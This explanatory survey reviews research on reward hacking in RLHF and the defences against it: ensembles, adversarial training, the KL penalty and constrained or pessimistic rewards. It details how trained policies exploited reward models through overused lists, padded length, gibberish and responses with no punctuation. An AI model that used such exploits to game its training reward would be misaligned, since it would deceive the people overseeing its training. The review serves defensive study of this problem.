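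Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this idea on summaries of Reddit posts. By their count, choosing clips by disagreement had helped in about three-quarters of the games and robotics tasks in the 2017 experiments. They built their ensembles from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each member had its own randomly initialised final layer and trained on its own random half of the data.

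The researchers used a pool of almost 93,000 comparisons that people had already labelled for Stiennon and colleagues. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. One version picked the comparison where the ensemble members' predictions varied most, another picked the one where the combined prediction was closest to 50%, and a third picked the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random.

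To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the data and used its predictions to generate new labels. This gave them the correct probability for every comparison, so they could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error rose only from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42, at which point disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

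Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves the ensemble members little room to differ.

Little evidence therefore supports the agenda's first use of ensembles for language models. The evidence against it is also limited, because it comes from one task in which the system could choose only among existing pairs of summaries. New pairs written to expose the ensemble's disagreements might have been more informative.

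### Rules for combining scores

To make a policy act cautiously, developers have to turn several scores for a response into one reward. Researchers have mainly compared these rules:

- The mean adds the scores and divides by the number of reward models.
- The minimum uses the lowest score.
- The mean minus a spread penalty subtracts λ times the spread of the scores, where the spread is their standard deviation or variance and λ sets how cautious the rule is.

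Suppose three reward models score three responses. Response A is worth 2 points, and all three scores are close to that. Response B is worth 1, but one reward model badly overrates it. Response C is worth 0.5, and all three overrate it. With λ = 1 and the standard deviation as the spread, the rules give:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
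| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The mean ranks B above A because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The minimum and the penalised mean rank A above B. But every rule ranks C first. C's scores are all too high, but they are close together, so the penalty is tiny and the error can't be detected from the scores.

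Both rules can also reject good responses. Suppose an excellent but unusual answer gets scores of 5, 5 and 1 because one reward model underrates it. The minimum is 1.0 and the penalised mean is 1.8, so both rules prefer the ordinary response A. Disagreement alone does not show which reward models are right, so the agenda's problem of telling loopholes from creative solutions remains in another form.

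Taking the minimum also requires all the reward models to use the same scale. Because a reward model's score has no natural zero, one member might score every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the others, and its scores would then not affect the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. Scores of 12 and 11 make the same prediction as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, because both pairs differ by 1, but the penalty is zero for the second pair.

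### Less overoptimisation with cautious rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measuring spread by variance. David Krueger, a co-author of the agenda, was one of the four researchers. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people.

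Each ensemble had five reward models, with 44 million parameters per model in most experiments. All five started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

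Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gold reward never fell as n grew when ensembles used the minimum or the variance penalty, but it fell with the mean when labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01), which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and the resulting policy had a clearly lower gold reward.

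Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members' scores differed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated, like response B, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Ensembles of four and five reward models performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Ensembling added to the gains from larger reward models or more data. Even reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy, worked better as an ensemble.

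However, the gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment could not reveal biases the ensemble learned from the gold model. Reversing some of the labels did not test for this either, because those labels were chosen at random, whereas human annotators often share consistent preferences that differ from what the developer wants.

### Different pretraining helps more

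Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of an assistant's replies. They trained others to judge whether news summaries were factually consistent with the original articles.

To find out what makes an ensemble diverse, they pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which also determined what part of a large text collection each one saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

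On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models performed almost identically. The largest models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 summaries, two with different pretraining picked different summaries more than half the time. Reward models with different pretraining also gave lower scores to each other's top-ranked responses than those with the same pretraining did.

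Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that did not. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected summaries beat those of the starting policy. With reward models of 3 billion parameters and the mean as the rule, the results for best-of-n sampling were:

| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
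| Ensemble with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human data as the others and might have shared their errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, another Google language model, as a judge. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single reward models on both tasks. On summaries, it rated ensembles with different pretraining significantly higher than those with shared pretraining, but on the assistant's replies the difference was not significant in best-of-n sampling.

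In reinforcement learning, judged quality sometimes fell while the training reward rose. When the larger reward model scored quality, this was most common with single reward models and still frequent with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, it happened only in ensembles of the smallest reward models. PaLM 2's judgements revealed more exploitation than the larger reward model's scores.

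The choice of rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse. Cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where Eisenstein and colleagues thought variation between members might be a bigger problem. Such variation may also explain why cautious rules helped Coste and colleagues more, since their reward models were much smaller and some were trained on noisy labels.

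### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring a response with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one of the same size. Training the five can still be practical if they share a pretrained model. Coste and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning several copies takes much less computation than pretraining a larger model. Ensembles whose members are pretrained separately lose this advantage, because developers have to repeat pretraining, the stage that takes the most computation, for each member.

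To avoid running several reward models, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights into one. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point remain similar enough for averaging to work, which it normally wouldn't for unrelated networks. They reported that, on a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single unaveraged reward model.

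This saving has two drawbacks. The members must share their pretraining, so the method cannot use differences in pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The averaged model also produces only one score, so developers cannot penalise disagreement between members or use it to choose questions for people.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three final layers, each producing its own score. This takes little more computing power than a single reward model. With a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this design reduced the overoptimisation seen with a single score. But the three scores depend on the same earlier layers, so any error there affects all of them.

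### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent some exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that became much more common during reinforcement learning. In the human comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the post. Summaries rewarded for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which gave the policy fewer chances to make errors.

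As a possible explanation, Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data but tend to underestimate it far from that data. Reinforcement learning can push the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their scores agree, as they did for response C.

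Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed this limit mathematically. Suppose the errors of J reward models all have variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two members is ρ. The error of their mean score then has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each reward model's error has variance σ², averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

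The remaining error matters more as optimisation becomes stronger. Suppose a developer draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the error of the mean is normally distributed with variance v, Afrin and Shihab's result implies that the chosen response is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 raises this limit by about 41%, and the developer would have to halve the variance to offset the increase.

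They also proved that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models all give a response 4 points. The response may be worth 4, or it may be worth 1, with all five scores 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule for combining them can distinguish the cases. Disagreement reflects only the errors that differ between members, which averaging already reduces. Detecting shared errors requires outside evidence, such as answers that someone can verify.

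In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8. But they measured the errors against another learned reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors that the four share, so the four may be equivalent to more than 1.5 independent models.

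A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers. An ensemble of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, but choosing by the mean of the five scores was right on only 10% of the problems. On another 27%, the ensemble chose a wrong answer even though at least one of the 32 available was correct. No other rule for combining the scores did reliably better than the mean. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so the exact figures are weak evidence about stronger models.

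*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The paper considers the average score that reward models would give if their training were repeated endlessly. It proves that a policy trained on the mean of n reward models approaches the result of training on this long-run average, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding reward models therefore brings the policy closer to the best result the KL penalty allows if the long-run average is correct, but closer to overusing lists if the training process always produces reward models that overrate them.

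The same mathematics suggests why a KL penalty remains useful alongside an ensemble. If the penalty has strength β, overrating a response by one point makes the ideal policy favour it by an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If only one of five members overrates the response by one point, the mean is too high by 0.2 points, and the factor is 7.4 even with β = 0.1. If all five overrate it by one point, averaging does not help, but a stronger KL penalty still reduces the factor.

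The agenda's second use therefore has better support than the first, but ensembles provide only part of the caution it called for. They make it harder for a policy to exploit one reward model's mistake, so training can continue longer before quality falls. They are least reliable on responses far from the training data, where Leike and colleagues had thought better uncertainty estimates would be needed.

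Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. used uncertainty only to lower the reward. They did not test the agenda's other suggestion, that an uncertain agent should ask a person. Asking might have corrected exploits like response B, where the reward models' scores conflict. It would have helped less with the overused lists, because the agent has no reason to ask when the reward models agree.

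## Does searching for exploits in advance make reward models robust?

An ensemble can steer a policy away from responses whose reward is uncertain, but it does not correct the errors in the reward models. Adversarial training is meant to correct them by training the reward model on correctly labelled examples of its own failures. A separate search looks for these failures, ideally before any policy has learned to exploit them, whereas online feedback relies on the policy to find them during training.

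### The agenda's proposal

Leike and colleagues noted that adversarial training was the most effective defence then known against inputs crafted to fool a neural network. It is fairly easy to apply to images, because a program can slightly change every pixel in a picture of a cat and keep the label "cat". There is no similarly simple way to alter behaviour or text while keeping the label, because changing one word can make a response better or worse.

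The agenda therefore proposed using other agents to search for exploits, much as companies hire "red teams" to attack their own computer systems. The user would then review what the agents found. The researchers worried that even if this solved the problem, it might require too much extra feedback.

The DeepMind researchers also recommended adversarial testing, in which an attacker tries to make a trained agent misbehave. Developers can use such tests to measure how often an agent fails, but testing does not change the reward model. To train the reward model on its failures, someone has to establish that the responses it scored highly are bad.

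### Finding rare failures in agents

The agenda cites one study, then under peer review, for both testing and training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for rare cases in which a simulated car hit a wall or a simulated humanoid fell over. A typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the researchers used to train the agent.

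When failures are this rare, a search provides almost no examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network on these records to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting position or on a given track. The search drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

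For a typical agent, the search found a crash after about 5 driving episodes and a fall after 33 humanoid episodes, while random testing took 1,000 and 110,000. The median speed-ups were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. The search also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing couldn't rank 36 of them because it had found no failures in any of the 36. Using the search, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable.

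The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If such an assumption is wrong, the search can miss failures. This happened with a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training and found no failures for one humanoid. The agent had learned to handle those conditions but still fell when started from other positions.

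Uesato and colleagues also had a simulator that reported every crash and fall. A reward model's failures are harder to recognise because a bad response can score as high as a good one.

### A policy trained to find exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, came closest to carrying out the agenda's proposal. They trained a language model to write responses that one reward model rates highly and a second rates poorly, and they took the second model's low score as a sign that the response was bad. The search policy earns

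R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ is a weight, which they set between 8 and 12. The policy earns this only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it receives a much lower reward.

Suppose λ is 10 and an average response scores 0 with both models. A response that scores 1 with the first and −2 with the second earns the search policy a reward of 1 + 10 × 2 = 21. The method needed both the threshold and the heavy weight on the second model's score. In one test, 93% of attacks succeeded with the full method, 16% with equal weights on the two scores, and none without the threshold.

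One round of adversarial training has four steps:

1. The search policy trains against the current reward model, and the researchers collect the responses it writes.
2. They keep responses that score above the threshold and on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual.
3. They pair each one with an ordinary response that the reward model rates above average, and label the ordinary response as better.
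4. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

#### Attacks on leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues first ran the search against three large reward models that had done well on a public benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the response found by the search to an ordinary one, but the judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each model, and two language models judged 128.

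| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper reports a success rate of over 80%, which roughly matches the human judgements. Llama's figure of 24% differs greatly from those of the other judges. The researchers warned that a language-model judge may fall for the same responses as the reward model and so understate how often the attack works.

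Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model favored long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model favored responses without punctuation. Exploits found in one model worked weakly or not at all on the others, so developers would have to search each new reward model separately rather than rely on a list of known exploits.

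#### Training on what the search found

Bukharin and colleagues tested the full cycle on smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. They stopped after two rounds because the search no longer succeeded, then trained ordinary policies against the resulting reward model. As judged by other models, these policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model.

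In a version of the experiment with a gold reward model, adversarial training raised the best gold reward only slightly. Its main benefit was that quality stayed high for longer. Part of this benefit may not require searching for exploits. RRM, a simpler method that adds responses written for other prompts to the training data, also did well, though training with it was less stable.

#### When disagreement signals a bad response

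The researchers used the same gold reward model to check whether disagreement between two reward models indicates low quality. On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement was practically useless as a sign of quality. On responses from the search policy, the correlation was −0.70. The first reward model's scores were similar in both sets, so they do not explain the difference.

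Bukharin and colleagues concluded that large disagreements are a useful sign of a bad response but small ones are mostly noise. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from every score, as some ensemble rules do, may therefore only make the reward less accurate on ordinary responses. However, the stronger correlation, for large disagreements, comes from responses that a policy had learned to write so that the two reward models would disagree. Large disagreements that arise in ordinary training may be a weaker sign.

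### Searching without a second reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used the reward model to guide the search for its own failures. Their method, REFORM, trains a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it writes bad responses. At each step, this policy proposes its most likely next words, and REFORM favours the one that most raises the reward model's score. This should produce bad responses with high scores. REFORM needs no second reward model because it infers a response's quality from the policy that wrote it.

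The method also generates good responses that the reward model underrates. A well-trained policy proposes the words, and the method favours those that lower the score. Bukharin and colleagues search only for overrated responses. Correcting both kinds of error matters because a reward model that learns to give everything unusual a low score would also penalise the creative solutions that the agenda was meant to preserve.

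Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, and kept the variants that reversed its ranking. Adding the new pairs made the training data about 10% larger. The retrained reward models were generally more robust to padding, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the method makes reward models robust in general.

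Labels are more reliable in mathematics. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to introduce errors into correct solution steps and a reward model to detect them. The generator gets 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for one it catches, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. A program labels the steps by comparing them with a reference solution. The two models take turns training, and the reward model also trains on errors from earlier versions of the generator so that it keeps detecting them.

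When language models used the resulting reward model to choose their steps, they solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than with the best competing reward model. Juneja and colleagues reported a gain of 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. These results are evidence that the reward model judges solutions better, but Juneja and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained against it would take longer to exploit it.

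### What a failed search shows

The search by Bukharin and colleagues stopped finding exploits after two rounds, but others may have remained. Like an ensemble, it would almost certainly miss errors that its reward models share. If both models give a worthless response 3 points, the search policy earns 3 − 30 = −27, so training steers it away from such responses. The researchers acknowledged that their method can miss responses that fool all the reward models.

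Their search policy also started as an ordinary language model and wrote mostly readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They let a language model write a response, replaced every token (a word or piece of a word) according to a fixed random table, and gave the jumble to the reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the jumble's score. The method needs no second reward model to judge the text, since anyone can see that it is worthless.

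The attack targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The jumbled responses averaged −18 before training and 44 afterwards, compared with 17 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. After training, all 800 jumbled responses beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored −3 and never beat GPT-5's answer. The reward model thus gave low scores to most gibberish, including any a tester might have typed in as a check, but very high scores to the gibberish that the search found.

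Response length also mattered. In a variant of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. A search limited to shorter responses would have missed this exploit.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack an adversarially trained reward model, and they left training on their examples to future work. They also switched off the KL penalty. Ordinarily, a policy starts from fluent text, and the KL penalty strongly discourages it from producing such gibberish. Their result shows how much a narrower search can overlook, but it doesn't show what a policy would do in normal training.

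#### Protection against other attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested directly whether training on one kind of attack protects against others. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on different adversarial examples and attacked each in four ways. Three attacks edit a rejected response, one small change at a time, until it outscores the preferred one. The edits are typos and misplaced words, token swaps chosen with access to the network's internals, or word swaps that another language model finds plausible. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

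| Adversarial examples in training | Typos | Token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combination of methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on an attack helped most against that attack and somewhat against others. None of the reward models was trained on plausible word swaps, and attacks using these swaps still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Training on the other attacks together made word-swap attacks harder, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 83.

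The success rates are high partly because Tamber and colleagues gave each attack up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates per round. A weaker attack can make a defence look better than it is. In their tests on a model that ranks search results, adversarial training appeared to reduce successful attacks far more when each attack could try far fewer edits.

Partial protection was still useful in training. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models with and without the combined defence. In comparisons between the two, Gemini 3 Flash picked the policy trained with the defence about 46% of the time and the one trained without it 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest ties. The policy trained with the defence also moved less far from its starting point. The researchers took this as a sign of less reward hacking, but they did not track a gold reward during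 training, so the evidence is indirect.

### Whether the cost was affordable

The agenda's concern about the amount of feedback has not proved justified so far, mainly because researchers left out the user's review. Bukharin and colleagues used no new human labels in training, but their method needed more computation. Two rounds of adversarial training and the final policy took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

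Human review would probably have been feasible at this scale. Two rounds added about 2,000 pairs, whereas Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for a single summarisation task in 2019. Review might also have improved the data. In about a fifth of the pairs from the attacks on the two Nemotron models, people did not judge the found response to be worse. If automatic labels are wrong that often in training, the reward model learns to penalise some acceptable responses. People could also catch errors that both reward models share, provided the search found responses that trigger those errors.

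It is less clear how much work it takes to find a wide enough range of exploits. When Bukharin and colleagues added more than about 1,000 of the examples they had found, the resulting policies got worse. They attributed this to the examples being too similar, so running the same search for longer is unlikely to be enough. Developers may need a different search for each kind of exploit, and people to check the results that a program can't.

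## Which other defences came into use, and had the agenda listed them?

Researchers working with language models have tried four of the agenda's five remedies for reward hacking: online feedback, adversarial training, and versions of off-policy feedback and side-constraints. The fifth, model-based reinforcement learning, is mainly a defence against tampering. Two of the most widely used defences, the KL penalty and rewards that a program can check, are not among the agenda's ten approaches.

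### Written principles and rubrics

Off-policy feedback was meant to train the reward model on bad outcomes before the agent had caused them. Leike and colleagues suggested giving this feedback in natural language, and compared this to how people learn about bad outcomes from stories. They hoped a system could learn to translate people's sentences into the rigid format of the reward model's training data.

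Language models have made this much easier, because they can apply a written rule to a response. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses according to a list of written principles, and a reward model trains on its choices. Other developers give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for marking a response. A principle such as "do not invent sources" covers responses that no policy has written yet, so it can serve as the advance warning that the agenda described.

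However, someone has to foresee the exploit. The penalties in Baldo and colleagues' experiment were also written rules, but their detecting model added them only after the policy had started using an exploit. A judge can also fail to apply a rule. Liu and colleagues rewrote their judge's instructions to warn against one policy's invented refusals, but the judge kept rewarding them.

*AutoRule* (2025) tested whether rules make a reward harder to exploit. It extracted rules from a public set of preference comparisons and rewarded a policy for following them. It compared this run with three others, each lasting two full passes through the training data, and checked for declines in quality during training. A method that corrected for response length reduced reward hacking on prompts like those in training, and the rules reduced it on both those and unfamiliar prompts. This result is encouraging,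 but it comes from a single run with rules. Because the rules came from existing comparisons, the experiment also did not test warnings about exploits missing from the data.

Envelope sampling is a closer match to the agenda's idea. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *How to post-train on a surrogate* for tasks where expert labels are expensive. A judge may agree with experts on typical responses but badly overrate a few rare ones. If the judge overrates one response in a thousand, a hundred labelled responses have about a 90% chance of including none of these errors. The researchers therefore work out which responses a policy trained against the uncorrected judge would produce, and give extra weight to the rarer ones. Experts label a sample of these, and developers use the labels to correct the judge, for example by revising its rubric, before the real training begins.

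Dandapanthula and colleagues tried this on clinical notes and on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with labels on the starting model's ordinary responses, but decreased when they used envelope samples instead. The method assumes that the judge already agrees fairly closely with the experts, which developers usually cannot verify.

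### Constraints on the reward

A side-constraint blocks an action, however much reward the agent could earn by taking it. The agenda also mentioned a version that enforces limits during policy updates. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this version to the rewards themselves. They reasoned that each reward is a useful guide only up to a certain value, so training should raise it to that value and no further.

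Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched the original reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality first improved and then declined. The two rewards also influenced each other, so the best pair of target values differed from those the researchers found by examining each reward alone.

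In the version that worked best, the policy had to bring both rewards to their targets while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Training automatically increased the weight on each reward while the reward was below its target, and could make the weight negative once the reward had passed it. This version and a similar one did better than ordinary training with a KL penalty. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the best version was also more stable. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A simpler design, which maximised the total reward with a cap on each part, did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

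The evidence is limited to one small model and two simple rewards, and quality was measured as an average of automatic scores. Finding the targets also requires some access to true quality, which developers lack. Because the method adjusts weights, it discourages excessive reward but does not rule it out.

Constrained training seems to have remained a research method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted it to a single learned reward model, but only as a baseline for comparison with a new method.

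### The KL penalty and early stopping

Most developers who use RLHF limit the policy in a simpler way, by penalising it for moving away from its starting point. For a response y to a prompt x, the penalised reward is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, this is the average score minus β times the KL divergence.

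Suppose the starting model writes a trick response 1% of the time and an honest one 99% of the time, and the reward model gives the trick 5 points and the honest response 3. Let β be 0.5. If training has raised the trick's probability to 90%, its penalised reward is 5 − 0.5 × log(0.9/0.01), or 2.75. The honest response is now rarer than it was at the start, so the same term raises its reward from 3 to 4.15. Further training will therefore make the honest response more common. The two penalised rewards are equal when the policy uses the trick about 36% of the time. With β = 1 they are equal at 7%, and with β = 0.2 at above 99%.

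The penalty does not depend on whether a response is good. If the rare response deserved its 5 points, the penalty would still hold it at 36%.

The agenda understandably omitted the KL penalty. The penalty gives some protection against reward model exploitation by keeping the trained model close to a pretrained language model, but most of the agents in the experiments behind the agenda started with random behaviour, which was not worth preserving.

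#### Does the penalty beat stopping early?

A developer could instead train without a penalty and stop before quality falls. Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths and plotted their gold reward against their KL divergence from the starting model. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with and without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at some point along the curve, much as stopping early would. But it did raise the score from the smaller reward model, which widened the gap between that score and the gold reward.

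In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues said they were less confident in this result than in others, because it was sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy from its most recent version. This limit seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did, and they did not know why.

Even if early stopping and a KL penalty achieve the same best results, early stopping requires a reliable sign that quality has begun to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues pointed out that developers can get one by repeatedly collecting new human ratings during training, but that this is expensive. A KL penalty needs no new ratings during training, though choosing its strength still requires some measure of quality.

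Leaving out both can make a model worse than it was at the start. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. When they used a KL penalty, a language-model judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 40.2% of the time. Without the penalty, the figure was 7.2%, compared with 25.6% for the starting model. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because Xu, Kang and colleagues compared the policies at the end of training and not at their best.

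### Training that allows for reward errors

The KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting model equally. Newer methods aim to apply caution only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. The agenda had suggested this kind of caution, but not as a remedy for reward hacking.

Xu and colleagues made the reward model pessimistic. After training it on human comparisons as usual, they repeatedly sampled up to 128 summaries per post, picked the one it scored highest, and trained it to lower that summary's score relative to an ordinary one. The reward model also had to keep predicting the human comparisons, which stopped it from lowering scores indiscriminately. This resembles the agenda's adversarial training, except that nobody checks whether the highest-scoring summary is bad.

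A policy trained against the pessimistic reward model with no KL penalty won 40.8% of comparisons with human-written summaries, about the same as ordinary training with the penalty. But it moved much further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 114 instead of 9.2. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward reduced the win rate to 36.0%. A large KL divergence therefore does not always indicate exploitation, and the usual penalty can exclude good policies. The experiments used small models and no human judges.

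Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, left the reward model unchanged and altered how the policy learns from its scores. Like Lyu and colleagues, they used a training method that reinforces a response if it scores above the average of its group (the responses to the same prompt) and discourages it otherwise. The worst mistakes occur when the reward model puts a bad response on the wrong side of the average. The researchers therefore calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move each response to the other side:

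Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here A is the response's score minus the group average, h is the list of numbers that the final layer converts into a score, and h̄ is the average of h over the group. Training then multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution.

Suppose two responses both score 0.6 above average, but h differs from the group's average by 2 for the first and by 6 for the second. Then Δ is 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With ε = 0.15, the first response keeps half its weight and the second gets a weight of −0.5, so training makes the second slightly less likely even though it scored above average.

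Ono and colleagues measured how often a gold judge preferred the policy's responses to reference responses:

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Cautious training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
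| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

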